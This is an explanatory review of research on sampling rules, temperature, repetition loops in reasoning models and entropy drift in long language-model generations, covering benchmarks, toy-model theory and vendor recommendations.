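In Arena-Write, nine models wrote texts of at least 2,000 words and could stop on their own. A text counted as healthy if it didn't end in a loop and every judged passage scored at least 6 for coherence. At T = 1, 90% to 93% of the texts were healthy under each truncation rule, compared with 78% under pure sampling. At T = 2, the share was still 93% for top-nσ but fell to 74% for p-less, 69% for min-p, 15% for top-k, 10% for Top-H and 1% for nucleus sampling.

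T = 2 is far above normal use, so the intermediate results are more relevant to someone who wants a little extra variety. At T = 1.5, min-p, p-less and top-nσ each kept at least 90% of the texts healthy, while nucleus sampling kept 23% healthy.

### Forced fiction

A harder test disabled the token that ends a text and made ten models write 16,000 tokens of a novel. In one premise, an engineer discovers that a spaceship's navigation system has been changing course for three hundred years. A story counted as looping if, from some point on, nearly every part of it consisted mostly of repeated 32-token sequences. The scores are for the first and last judged passages.

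| Method | Loops, T = 1 | Loops, T = 1.5 | Loops, T = 2 | Score, T = 1 | Score, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 100% | – | – | 4.8 → 2.5 | – |
| Pure sampling | 41% | 3% | 0% | 4.0 → 2.5 | 1.0 → 1.0 |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 56% | 0% | 0% | 5.2 → 2.7 | 2.0 → 1.2 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 95% | 5% | 0% | 5.2 → 2.5 | 1.0 → 1.0 |
| Top-H | 97% | 20% | 0% | 4.8 → 2.6 | 1.8 → 1.1 |
| Min-p, f = 0.1 | 97% | 64% | 9% | 5.2 → 2.5 | 3.8 → 1.6 |
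| p-less | 99% | 99% | 44% | 4.8 → 2.6 | 3.6 → 1.9 |
| Top-nσ, n = 1 | 100% | 90% | 71% | 5.2 → 2.5 | 5.1 → 2.4 |

At T = 1, the choice of truncation rule made almost no difference to judged quality. With every rule, quality started at about 5 and fell to about 2.5.

The loop rates are far higher than in the 200-token GPT-2 texts from the paper that introduced nucleus sampling, partly because the models here had to keep writing past the point where they would have stopped. The models and the definition of a loop also differ, so the rates aren't directly comparable. Still, the early results don't show that nucleus sampling prevents loops in long texts.

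Texts with fewer loops also didn't have better endings. At T = 1, pure sampling looped less than half as often as nucleus sampling, but its last passages scored the same. At T = 2, nucleus sampling never looped because its text was incoherent from the first paragraph.

Six newer and mostly larger models wrote better openings, but their stories also deteriorated. At T = 1, scores fell from about 7 to about 4 under every truncation rule, and between 50% and 81% of the stories ended in a loop. The results also weaken the case for top-nσ over min-p. At T = 2, the two rules had similar scores, falling from 7.4 to 3.8 for top-nσ and from 7.2 to 4.0 for min-p, but 69% of the top-nσ stories looped, compared with 21% of the min-p stories.

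In a more natural version of the test, the models could end their output at any point, and the researchers then prompted them to continue. At T = 1, the loop rate fell to 50% for nucleus sampling, 39% for top-nσ and 4% for pure sampling. Final scores rose to between 3.8 and 4.5. Here the methods that looped least, pure sampling and top-k, had slightly higher final scores than the rest, but with about 42 stories per method, the differences could be due to chance.

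### Coding agents

A coding agent is a model that runs commands and edits files until it has solved a task. Roush and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software issues from GitHub. A solution counts only if it passes the project's tests, so no judge is needed. The table shows the share of 100 issues that Qwen3.5-9B resolved.

| Method | T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
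| Pure sampling | 34% | 0% | 0% |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 37% | 3% | 0% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 36% | 1% | 0% |
| Top-H | 33% | 25% | 0% |
| Min-p, f = 0.1 | 35% | 50% | 16% |
| p-less | 33% | 49% | 50% |
| Top-nσ, n = 1 | 36% | 45% | 51% |

The failing agents mostly couldn't write valid commands. A single stray character can make a command unusable. At T = 1.5, agents with nucleus sampling produced an average of 6.6 malformed commands per task, compared with 0.08 for top-nσ. At T = 2, their sessions ended after three to nine steps.

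Judging by the scores for p-less and top-nσ, a higher temperature might help an agent whose candidate set stays small. At T = 1, more of the agents ran out of steps before submitting a solution. However, top-nσ scored 46% at both T = 1 and T = 2 on 100 fresh issues, so the apparent gain may not be reliable. The collapse of nucleus sampling did recur on the fresh issues and in two larger Qwen3.5 models.

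Gemma-4-31B was an exception. At T = 1.5 it resolved about half of the issues under every rule, and when it wrote fiction, the nucleus still contained a median of one token. Roush and colleagues suspect that a cap on Gemma's logits keeps the distribution peaked, but they didn't test this. Gemma's results are another sign that sensitivity to temperature depends heavily on the model.

Differences between sampling rules can appear well below T = 1.5 when outputs are long. Qwen3.8-27B, which reasoned at length before each answer, solved 61% to 64% of a set of programming problems under every rule up to T = 1. At T = 1.3, its score fell to 51% with nucleus sampling (p = 0.95) but stayed at about 63% with the other rules.

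### Reading long documents

Roush and colleagues tested retrieval by hiding 16 key-value pairs in novels of 8,000 to one million tokens and asking for each value. At T = 1, the share of values retrieved at each length was about the same for every sampling rule. At T = 1.5 and one million tokens, the share was 78% with p-less, 75% with top-nσ, 73% with min-p, 59% with nucleus sampling and 48% with pure sampling.

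The gap grew with document length, which the researchers attribute to the model becoming less certain of the answer. The entropy of the first answer token rose from 0.02 at 8,000 tokens to 0.37 at one million, and with this uncertainty, a rule that keeps low-probability tokens at high temperature produces wrong digits. The stricter rules prevented that additional loss but did not retrieve noticeably more than the others did at T = 1.

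The rules' scores differed more on LongBench v2, a set of multiple-choice questions about documents of up to 120,000 tokens. Even at T = 1, top-nσ scored 39.5% and nucleus sampling 36.6%, a statistically significant difference. Lowering the temperature to 0.7 raised nucleus sampling to 38.8%, closing most of the gap.

The choice of sampling rule mattered no more for writing with long prompts than with short ones. Six models continued novels after 2,000 to 64,000 tokens of text, and three of them also did so after 128,000. At T = 1, rules that exclude the tail and rules that admit it scored within 0.4 points of each other at every length. At T = 1.3, the rules that exclude the tail scored 1.2 to 1.4 points higher, with no trend as the context grew.

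### Keeping the set fixed

The results so far do not show whether high temperature harms text by admitting bad tokens or by spreading probability too evenly among good ones. Roush and colleagues separated these effects by choosing the candidate tokens at T = 1 and applying the higher temperature only to those tokens. Four models generated 8,000 tokens of fiction with each method.

At T = 2, this change raised the average quality score from 2.6 to 4.6 for min-p, from 1.3 to 4.5 for Top-H and from 2.9 to 4.2 for p-less. All three of the higher scores at least matched those at T = 1, so the new tokens these rules admitted explain the whole decline.

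Nucleus sampling recovered only from 1.0 to 2.7, compared with 4.7 at T = 1, and top-k stayed at 1.4. Both methods already keep some low-probability tokens at T = 1. The median nucleus had two tokens, but the mean was 73, because the nucleus becomes very large where the model is uncertain. Sampling rarely picks the worst of these tokens at T = 1 but picks them much more often at T = 2.

LongProc, which scores long structured outputs such as tables by fixed rules instead of a model judge, gave a similar result. Fixing the set raised the score of nucleus sampling with p = 0.95 from 1% to 25% at T = 1.5, and the score of min-p from 15% to 25% at T = 2.

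Better settings can provide some of the same protection. In a sweep of 22 settings on eight models, min-p with f = 0.3 still scored above 4 at T = 2.5, but with f = 0.1 its score collapsed soon after T = 1.6. Every nucleus setting had fallen below 1.5 by T = 1.6. Top-nσ held up to T = 3 with n = 1 or less, but failed at high temperatures with a larger n. Across the settings with logged set sizes, quality tended to fall as the typical number of candidates rose (correlation −0.77), whichever rule selected them.

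A small candidate set also limits the effect of temperature. In about half of all steps, top-nσ kept only one candidate, so the next token would be the same at any temperature. The quality scores don't measure how much separate stories differ. On a set of science questions, Tan and colleagues found that the n-gram diversity of p-less and min-p answers stayed between 0.62 and 0.64 from T = 0.5 to T = 2.

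### Removing loops at high temperature

Small candidate sets make loops harder to leave, as Chen and Wang found in their tests. Roush and colleagues tried two remedies on eight of the ten models. One of them, DRY, penalizes repeated sequences. It reduced loops in forced fiction at T = 1 from at least 95% to between 27% and 38%, but changed the average quality score by at most 0.2 points.

The second remedy made every rule keep at least the two most probable tokens. At T = 1 this had little effect, because inside a loop the second token may have a probability of one in a million. At T = 2 that probability rises to about one in a thousand, so the token is chosen often enough to end a loop. The share of top-nσ stories that ended in a loop fell from 75% to 2%, and quality stayed almost the same.

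The same change harmed coding agents, which often need one exact token. Keeping two candidates at every step raised the number of malformed commands from 0.06 to 9.6 per task for top-nσ agents at T = 2, and these agents resolved only 22% of the issues.

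## Loops in reasoning models

A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before it answers, often using thousands of tokens to try approaches, check results and start again. Looping had become less common as models grew and their training data improved, but it returned with reasoning models. Pipis, Garg and colleagues found that every open reasoning model they tested looped at low temperatures (*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, 2025).

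Length alone raises the risk of looping. If every 100 tokens carry a 0.1% chance of starting a loop that never ends, a 200-token text has a 0.2% chance of looping and a 30,000-token chain of thought has a 26% chance. Chains of thought also often restate the problem or go back to an earlier step, so a model trained on them learns to return to earlier points. The instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 and Phi-4, which answer without a long chain of thought, barely looped in the same tests, while reasoning models from the same families looped heavily.

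### Loop rates on competition problems

Pipis and colleagues tested nine models on the 60 problems of the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a US mathematics contest for high-school students. Each model answered each problem 20 times at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, with up to 30,000 tokens per response. The researchers counted a response as a loop if some 30-gram appeared at least 20 times. A looser rule, counting any 10-gram that appeared 10 times, would have raised QwQ-32B's loop rate at T = 0 from 4% to 49%, but nearly all the extra cases they inspected were false alarms, such as an algebraic expression that the solution legitimately reused.

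Most of the models had learned by distillation, which means training a student model on text written by a teacher model. These are the loop rates with greedy decoding:

| Model | Teacher | Loops at T = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1 | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | DeepSeek-R1 | 37% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | DeepSeek-R1 | 54% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | QwQ-32B | 30% |
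| OpenThinker3-7B | QwQ-32B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | – | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | o3-mini | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | o3-mini | 45% |

Greedy decoding gives nearly the same response every time, so the effective sample size for these rates is closer to 60 problems than to 1,200 responses. The gap between OpenThinker3-1.5B and its teacher is still large, since the smaller model looped on roughly 18 problems and the teacher on two or three. Loops became rarer in every model as the temperature rose and largely disappeared at the higher temperatures.

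Pipis and colleagues concluded that errors in learning are a key cause. A student that copied its teacher's distribution perfectly would loop no more often than the teacher. Within each family, smaller models, which presumably copy less accurately, looped more. But the table shows large differences between models of the same size. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B looped about nine times as often as QwQ-32B, and the two 1.5B models differed by a factor of 2.5, so the training recipe seems to matter at least as much as size.

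Harder problems also produced more loops. The comparison, run at T = 0, used the 20 problems on which each model was least accurate at T = 0.8 and the 20 on which it was most accurate. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of the hard ones and 13% of the easy ones. The Phi-4 models looped more on the easy ones, because they often found the answer and then kept repeating that they would write it in plain text, which difficulty can't explain.

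### Two kinds of loop

In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) reported no significant link between looping and model size, which seems to contradict the AIME results. They built LoopBench, 700 problems of types that tend to cause loops, such as computing square roots to hundreds of digits, solving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and analyzing logical paradoxes. They counted loops of sentences separately from loops of digits.

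| Model | Sentence loops | Digit loops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 44.9% | 17.1% | 62.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.1% | 19.1% | 56.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 36.0% | 14.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.4% | 18.9% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 5.4% | 22.0% | 27.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.3% | 26.4% | 30.7% |

Sentence loops became rarer with model size in both families. In Qwen3, digit loops became more common at the same time, so the total hardly changed. The two papers therefore agree about sentence loops, the kind that Pipis and colleagues mainly studied. Across families, size predicts little about how often a model loops, as on the AIME problems.

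Sentence loops were common only in reasoning models, whereas digit loops occurred just as often in models without reasoning training and persisted at T = 1. Some digit loops may not be faults, since the decimals of a fraction can repeat forever. Duan and colleagues limited the requested precision to 500 digits so that they could distinguish a long calculation from an endless one.

The rates are high because the researchers chose tasks that cause loops. On the 2025 AIME problems, the same models looped in at most 10% of responses at the paper's "balanced" sampling settings. Commercial models from 2025 looped less often than most open ones. With reasoning turned on, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro looped on about 5% of LoopBench, and almost all of those loops were in digits.

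### When the next step is hard to learn

Pipis and colleagues propose that a student model loops when the step that makes progress is hard to learn and a step that leads back is easy. Suppose that at some point in an argument, the teacher model takes the correct next step with probability 0.7 and goes back to restate the problem with probability 0.3. There are five possible next steps, and a different one is correct in each of five equally common situations. The student can't distinguish the situations, so it has to use the same probabilities in all of them.

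Their Proposition 3.1 gives the probabilities that training will produce. Let p be the teacher's probability of going back and n the number of steps the student confuses. If the student goes back with probability q(0) and takes step i with probability q(i), its average log loss is

loss = −p · log q(0) − ((1 − p)/n) · Σ log q(i), with the sum running over the n steps.

Since the probabilities must sum to 1, the loss is smallest when each one equals the share of cases in which its action occurs:

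q(0) = p and q(i) = (1 − p)/n.

With p = 0.3 and n = 5, the student still goes back with probability 0.3, but each of the five steps gets only 0.7/5 = 0.14. Going back is therefore the most probable single action, so greedy decoding chooses it at every visit and never leaves the loop. Greedy decoding from the teacher's probabilities would make progress every time. Confusing three steps is enough to cause the loop, because each then gets about 0.7/3 = 0.23, which is less than 0.3.

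Sampling gets the student out, but slowly. If wrong steps lead back to the start, the student needs an average of 1/0.14 = 7.1 visits to the fork before it takes the correct step, while the teacher needs 1/0.7 = 1.4. Applying temperature to the student's six probabilities gives the following:

| Temperature | Chance of going back | Chance of the correct step | Average visits needed |
|---|---|---|---|
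| 0 | 100% | 0 | no end |
| 0.2 | 90% | 2% | 50 |
| 0.5 | 48% | 10% | 9.6 |
| 1 | 30% | 14% | 7.1 |
| 2 | 23% | 15% | 6.5 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first small increase in temperature. Even an infinite temperature would make the six actions equally likely, so the student would still need six visits. Temperature can't provide the information the student lacks. In a real model, temperatures above 1 would also make unsuitable tokens more likely.

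### The star-graph experiments

To see whether trained networks behave this way, Pipis and colleagues used a path-finding task based on earlier work by Bachmann and Nagarajan. The task uses a star graph, in which several spokes lead outwards from a central root node. The network reads a shuffled list of the graph's connections, along with a start node next to the root and a goal node at the end of one spoke. It must then write a walk from the start to the goal.

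Choosing the right spoke is hard because the network has to trace the path back from the goal. At every other node, only one connection leads onward, so the network can look it up. In the training walks, each move went one node closer to the goal with probability 0.7 and back to the start with probability 0.3.

The researchers trained a transformer with about 85 million parameters on two million such walks. With five spokes of four steps each, greedy decoding mostly went back and forth between the start and the root. It reached the goal in 5.5% of cases, whereas picking a spoke at random would have reached it in 20%. When they shortened the spokes to two steps, the network learned to choose the right spoke and stopped looping.

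A higher temperature ended most loops on the longer spokes, but accuracy stayed near 20%. The training walks never entered a wrong spoke, so the network had not learned to try a different one after returning. The estimate of 7.1 visits therefore doesn't apply to this version.

In another version, the training walks included some exploration. At the root, they took the correct spoke with probability 0.5, went back with probability 0.3 and took a wrong spoke with probability 0.2 in total. At T = 1, the trained network reached the goal 72% of the time, but its walks averaged 67.4 steps, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner. This result is the main evidence for the paper's conclusion that temperature removes loops without removing the errors that cause them.

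These figures come from a version of the paper corrected after a reader found a mistake in how the original experiments handled padding, the filler tokens that bring training examples to equal length. The researchers retrained the affected networks, and their main conclusions did not change. The mistake did not affect the AIME tests.

### Repeating the same mistake

A network can also loop when no step is hard to learn. In another experiment, the training walks chose a spoke uniformly at random, followed it to the end and returned to the start if they had not found the goal. A perfect learner would give each of the five spokes a probability of 0.2. The trained network came close, with errors of about 0.05, but it made similar errors each time it returned to the start. Its most probable choice was the same on consecutive visits 80% of the time.

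Greedy decoding turned this slight preference into a loop. It visited one spoke an average of 11.8 times per walk and found the goal in 44% of cases. At the temperatures tested above zero, accuracy was about 99%. At T = 1 the walks were about as long as the training walks (29.6 steps compared with 29.9), so raising the temperature was enough to fix the looping in this task.

The second most probable spoke was also the same on 60% of consecutive visits, although greedy decoding never chose it. The preference therefore did not come only from copying the previous choice.

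The two causes can combine. Suppose there are ten spokes, and the teacher takes the correct one with probability 0.5 and each of four wrong ones with probability 0.125. At first the student can't tell the spokes apart. After it has followed a wrong spoke and returned, it can distinguish that one from the others, and it has learned that walks take such a spoke with probability 0.125. It spreads the remaining 0.875 evenly over the other nine, or about 0.097 each, so the spoke that just failed is now the most probable choice. In an experiment with these probabilities, greedy decoding reached the goal 15% of the time and sampling at T = 1 about 80%.

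Even a small amount of repetitive training data can make such loops worse. When one training walk in a thousand alternated between start and root, the probability of going back rose towards 1 as a loop continued. At T = 0.2, in the version without exploration, the average number of returns from the root increased from 6 to 34. This may be how rare repetitions in ordinary training text lead to the self-reinforcement that Xu and colleagues measured.

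### From toy graphs to real models

The response lengths on the AIME problems fit the theory. At high temperatures, where loops had mostly gone, the OpenThinker3 students still wrote considerably longer responses than their teacher. But a smaller model might need longer responses for other reasons, such as having more mistakes to correct, so the length gap alone isn't enough to show that hard steps are the cause.

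Pipis and colleagues looked for more direct evidence in two responses that OpenThinker3-1.5B generated with greedy decoding. In one, the model had to pair twelve letters into two-letter words and find the probability that the alphabetically last word contained G. It counted the pairings correctly, then kept restating that the letters in each word are in alphabetical order.

The researchers cut the response just before the final loop and let both models continue from there. All five greedy continuations by the student looped, and none of the teacher's did. They then sampled 50 continuations from each model and had GPT-5 check which contained a useful insight. At T = 0.7, 1 of the student's continuations did, compared with 34 of the teacher's. At T = 1, the numbers were 8 and 32. The higher temperature helped the student, but it still produced far fewer useful continuations than the teacher,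 as the theory predicts.

The other response contained repeated mistakes like those on the star graph. The student made an error in a divisibility problem, reached a contradiction, started again and made the same error several more times. Later it got stuck listing sets of three digits that add up to 17. When the teacher continued from that point with greedy decoding, it also looped every time, so errors in the student's training can't fully explain the loop. The student's confused text probably contributed, because the teacher had solved the problem when it took over earlier in the response.

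Two responses from one small model are only illustrations, and the researchers acknowledge that they couldn't list every possible next step in a real argument, as they could for a graph. Duan and colleagues provide broader support for the idea that models loop when they run out of useful steps. They grouped the sentences of a chain of thought by meaning and found that the model began cycling through the same few ideas, in different words, before it repeated any text exactly. Sentences also began with words such as "But" and "Wait" unusually often just before a loop.

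They used this to predict loops. A classifier reads the model's internal state after each sentence and gives a score x(i), and a running total adds up any excess over the normal level r:

S(i) = max(0, S(i−1) + x(i) − r).

The alarm sounds when the total stays above a threshold for several sentences. Across eight models, it detected 64% to 76% of sentence loops early, on average at least 1,300 tokens before the repetition began. It also sounded in 24% to 34% of responses that didn't loop. About half the test responses contained loops. If only 5% did, about one alarm in nine would be correct, so a system that stopped the model at every alarm would mostly interrupt responses that wouldn't have looped.

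### Training the loops away

If learning errors cause loops, better training should prevent them. Pipis and colleagues suggest finding the points in a teacher model's text that a student model predicts badly and adding short hints there. They also tested training walks that favored spokes not yet visited. Shifting 0.1 of probability from each visited spoke to the unvisited ones ended the looping, and greedy decoding then found the goal every time. They have not tried either idea on a real reasoning model.

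Liquid AI, a company that makes small models for phones and laptops, has tested other training methods on real models. In January 2026, Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking* reported how often its new model looped after each stage of training:

| After this stage | Loops |
|---|---|
| Mid-training, which included reasoning examples | 15.7% |
| Fine-tuning on reasoning examples | 15.0% |
| Preference training | 4.3% |
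| Reinforcement learning | 0.4% |

Training the model to imitate more reasoning examples hardly reduced looping. For preference training, the company generated six responses to each prompt and taught the model to favor the best one over a bad one. If any of the six looped, the company used a looping response as the bad one. It then applied reinforcement learning with a penalty for repeated n-grams. The penalty may have been essential, since adding light reinforcement learning to Phi-4-reasoning, which produced Phi-4-reasoning-plus, left the loop rate about the same. But the company didn't report a run without the penalty.

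A later method changes much less of the model. In July 2026, Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* described how to find the token where a loop starts and make other tokens more probable there. The company had a model write responses at low temperature and searched them for passages that occurred at least four times in a row. It then trained the model to avoid the first token of the first repeat and prefer up to 20 plausible alternatives from the model's own distribution. The training kept the logits of all other tokens close to their original values.

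The tokens that most often started a loop were ordinary words: "the" in 11% of cases, "So" in 5%, "Alternatively" in 3% and "Wait" in 3%. Suppressing them everywhere would have damaged the model's reasoning, so the company limited how often each one appeared in the training examples.

On difficult mathematics and programming prompts, loops fell from 10.2% to 1.4% in an early version of LFM2.5-2.6B. In Qwen3.5-4B with greedy decoding, they fell from 22.9% to 1%. Longer training tended to harm the models and often created new loops, so the company stopped training early. It sometimes repeated the procedure to catch loops that began at other tokens.

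Benchmark scores also rose, although the training examples taught the models no new mathematics or programming. Liquid AI concluded that the models could already reach many of the answers but had been getting stuck in loops. In terms of the star graph, the training made the student less likely to go back but didn't show it which spoke was right. That is apparently enough for many problems, so a remedy may not have to correct the learning error.

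The results also help explain why higher temperatures had seemed to improve reasoning. Before the training, the scores of LFM2.5-2.6B rose with temperature as loops became rarer. Afterwards, both models did best close to greedy decoding and got worse near T = 1. A higher temperature had helped these two models mainly by reducing loops, while otherwise lowering their accuracy somewhat. Both models are small, so the finding may not extend to large ones, and the company was testing its own method.

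### What the makers recommend

DeepSeek recommended running DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, at a temperature between 0.5 and 0.7, preferably 0.6, to prevent "endless repetitions or incoherent outputs". The model's *generation_config.json* sets the defaults to T = 0.6 and nucleus sampling at p = 0.95. Pipis and colleagues cite similar advice for QwQ-32B. The AIME results support a minimum temperature, but 0.6 isn't always enough to prevent loops. Qwen3-4B often looped at that recommended value in Chen and Wang's tests on structured text.

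Newer recommendations differ widely. According to the hosting company Together AI, DeepSeek recommends pure sampling (T = 1 and p = 1) for its V4 Pro model. Liquid AI's model card *LFM2.5 1.2B Thinking*, which covers the small model the company had trained against loops, lists a temperature of 0.05 and a repetition penalty of 1.05, though the company later called such penalties a "band-aid solution".

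Google said it advised keeping the temperature at 1 for Gemini 3 because it had optimized the model's reasoning for that value. It warned that problems at lower temperatures were most likely in complex mathematics and reasoning. Loops still occurred. In *Gemini 3 Flash Preview*, a post on Google's forum, a developer reported endless reasoning in 3% to 5% of requests when they sent more than 100 at once. This is one user's experience and doesn't show how common the problem was.

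Google has ignored sampling settings since it released Gemini 3.6 Flash in July 2026, and it says that later generations will return an error if a request includes them. It gave no reason for the change, and it advises developers who want more consistent output to write explicit rules into the system instruction. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, presence and frequency penalties already cause an error, so developers can't use those against loops either.

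Anthropic had already rejected non-default values of temperature, top-k and top-p on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. For Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, AWS's *Claude Fable 5* lists the permitted values as a temperature of 1 and a top-p of at least 0.99, which is almost pure sampling. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit all three settings. They can instead choose among five effort levels, which control how deeply the model reasons. Deng and colleagues noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol has no temperature setting.

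## Rising entropy in long continuations

Long texts can also fail by drifting. When a model picks a slightly unsuitable token, that token becomes part of the context, which then looks less like the human text the model was trained on. The model therefore spreads probability over more tokens and is more likely to pick another unsuitable one. As this repeats, the entropy of its predictions rises, whereas in a repetitive loop it falls towards zero.

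Researchers call this error accumulation. It can happen because a model is trained to predict human text one token at a time, but continues its own text when it generates.

### Entropy calibration

To detect drift, researchers compare two averages. The first is the log loss, the average surprisal per token that the model assigns to human text. The second is the entropy of its generations, the average surprisal per token that it assigns to text it has written itself by pure sampling. A model is entropy calibrated if the two are equal:

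average of −log P(generated text) = average of −log P(human text).

A model's text tends to be incoherent if its entropy is higher than the log loss, and repetitive if its entropy is lower. In the GPT-2 Large results of Holtzman and colleagues, the entropy of pure sampling exceeded the log loss by about 0.6 per token.

In *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019) measured entropy at each position, because an average over whole texts can't show whether the gap grows with length. They used more than 500 texts per model, each started from human writing. GPT-2 had a perplexity of 23.7 on human text. By step 700 of its own text, its perplexity was 61.2, equivalent to choosing among 61 equally likely tokens instead of 24. Perplexity also rose for three other models, the least affected going from 28.1 to 34.7.

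### How large the gap can become

Braverman and colleagues also proved a limit on the gap. Let ε be the amount by which the model's log loss exceeds the lowest possible value, T the length of the text and M the size of the vocabulary. Then

|log loss − entropy| ≤ √(2ε(T + 1)) · (log M + log(1/ε)/T).

The limit applies to a model with a tiny share of uniform randomness mixed in, so that no text has a probability near zero. The limit grows roughly with the square root of the length. With GPT-2's vocabulary and an ε of 0.00001, it allows a gap of 0.5 after 100 tokens, 1.5 after 1,000 and 4.8 after 10,000. Even a very good log loss therefore guarantees little about long texts.

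Suppose a model writes perfectly, but at every word has a one in 1,000 chance of switching permanently to random words. After 1,000 words, 63% of its texts have switched. On human text of the same length, the flaw raises the log loss by at most about 0.001 per word, which would be very hard to notice in a benchmark.

### Mirostat and the two directions of drift

In *Mirostat*, Basu et al. (2020) found that the sampling settings determine whether perplexity rises or falls as a text gets longer. They had the smallest GPT-2 model continue one passage by 900 tokens, ten times per setting. With a small k or p, perplexity fell and repetition increased, which they called the boredom trap. With a large k or p, perplexity rose and the text became incoherent, which they called the confusion trap. At some intermediate settings, found by trial and error, perplexity levelled off, as it did in the human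 continuation.

The examples continue a passage about Claude Shannon meeting Alan Turing. Nucleus sampling with p = 0.4 produced a text that kept repeating a sentence about a cipher and had a perplexity of 2.8. The text from pure sampling wandered from an open letter by Shannon to mentions of the Birmingham police and an extradition to Bavaria, and had a perplexity of 81. The human continuation had a perplexity of 39.

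Mirostat corrects the drift during generation. The user sets a target surprisal. After each token, the algorithm compares the token's surprisal with the target, then lowers k if the token was too surprising or raises it if the token was too predictable. In the original paper's tests, the average surprisal reached the target within a few tokens and stayed there.

The results are weaker evidence that Mirostat produces better text. Forty-three participants rated 300-token continuations at perplexities of about 6, 8, 16 and 32, and rated those at 8 highest for fluency, coherence and overall quality. But nucleus sampling received similar ratings at the same perplexity, so Mirostat's advantage was reaching a chosen perplexity reliably. Repetition also depended mostly on perplexity and hardly on the sampling method, which fits the later comparisons at equal diversity. Holding perplexity steady at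 a low target did not prevent repetition. With Mirostat holding it at 3.5, the text kept repeating that a project "was to be conducted by" a group of cryptographers.

### A model of derailment

These studies used small models by today's standards, so the problem might have disappeared with scale. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) uses a toy model to predict whether it does, then tests the prediction. The toy model is based on an idea close to the tail argument, that a language model has to give some probability to rare tokens, and a rare token in the context causes it to make mistakes.

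The toy model learns by counting m tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary in which the i-th most common token has probability proportional to 1/i^a. When a is small, the distribution has a heavy tail, with much of the probability on rare tokens. The model generates text by drawing tokens in proportion to their counts. If it draws a token that occurred only once in training, it draws all later tokens from a distribution whose entropy is higher by a constant C.

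If q is the chance of derailing at each step, the expected entropy at step t is

H(t) = (1 − q)^t · H(0) + (1 − (1 − q)^t) · (H(0) + C) ≈ H(0) + q·t·C.

The approximation holds while q·t is small. With q = 0.0001 and C = 3, the entropy has risen by about 0.3 after 1,000 tokens. The rise is proportional to q, so the question is how quickly more training data reduces q. For a very large vocabulary, the answer is

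q ∝ m^(1/a − 1).

A thousand times as much data makes derailing ten times less likely when a = 1.5, but cuts the chance by less than half when a = 1.1. With more data, some tokens that had occurred only once become familiar, but new tokens that occur only once also appear. When the tail is heavy, these new tokens nearly replace the ones that became familiar.

The toy model doesn't literally describe a modern language model, whose training data contains nearly every token in its vocabulary many times. Cao and colleagues suggest that the same reasoning applies to concepts, since some facts and situations will always appear only once in that data, but they did not test this directly.

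### Measurements on models up to 72 billion parameters

They then measured 19 base models (models without post-training) from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Llama 2 and Pythia families, ranging from 0.4 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each model received 128 tokens of a human text and continued it by up to 1,024 tokens with pure sampling. The texts were Wikipedia articles (WikiText), Reddit stories (WritingPrompts) and solutions to programming problems (CodeContests), with 5,000 examples of each.

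Entropy kept rising in the models' own text, while the log loss per token on human text stayed flat or fell slightly from beginning to end. For Wikipedia and stories, entropy rose about as fast in the large models as in the small ones, but for code it rose less in the larger models.

If the scaling exponent is s, a model c times as large has c^s times the calibration error. The table compares the measured exponents with those the toy model predicts from how heavy-tailed each dataset is.

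| Dataset | Tail exponent a | Predicted s | Measured s, Llama 2 and Pythia | Measured s, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText | 0.92 | 0.09 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| WritingPrompts | 1.11 | −0.10 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| CodeContests | 1.5 | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

Across all four families, the exponent was around −0.05 for prose and −0.3 for code. Going from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters would therefore reduce the error by about 22% for prose and 78% for code. With an exponent of −0.10, reducing the error tenfold takes 10^10 times as much data, far more than anyone could collect. At −0.3, it takes about 2,000 times as much.

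The agreement with the toy model is encouraging but rests on only three datasets, two of which behave almost alike. The formula doesn't strictly apply to WikiText, because a tail exponent below 1 is impossible in an infinite vocabulary. The prediction also concerns the amount of training data, while the measurements compare model sizes. Cao and colleagues assume that the two grow together, but all the Pythia models were trained on the same amount of data. The finding that larger models drift nearly as much as smaller ones on prose doesn't depend on the explanation.

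In excerpts from Qwen2.5-14B, text with an entropy of 0.07 was what looks like a copied encyclopedia entry on an episode of *The Office*. At 0.55, the model listed tropical storms one after another. At around 2.5, the text read like an ordinary article, and at 7.6 it was a string of meaningless characters. One excerpt in the middle range still contained a contradiction, with a game show that debuted on August 13 and continued "the following evening on August 19".

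### Does entropy always rise?

Other recent papers report entropy falling instead. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) generated text at T = 1 with a nucleus of p = 0.9 and measured the branching factor, the exponential of the average entropy. It usually fell as the text grew longer, in both base and post-trained models.

The sampling settings probably account for much of the disagreement. Cao and colleagues used pure sampling, while a nucleus of 0.9 removes the tokens most likely to derail a text. Yang and colleagues also calculated entropy after truncation, so their figures exclude uncertainty in the tail. Basu and colleagues had already found both trends in a single model when they changed only k or p. But nobody has yet tested the newer models under both settings with the same measure, so differences in models and tasks may also contribute.

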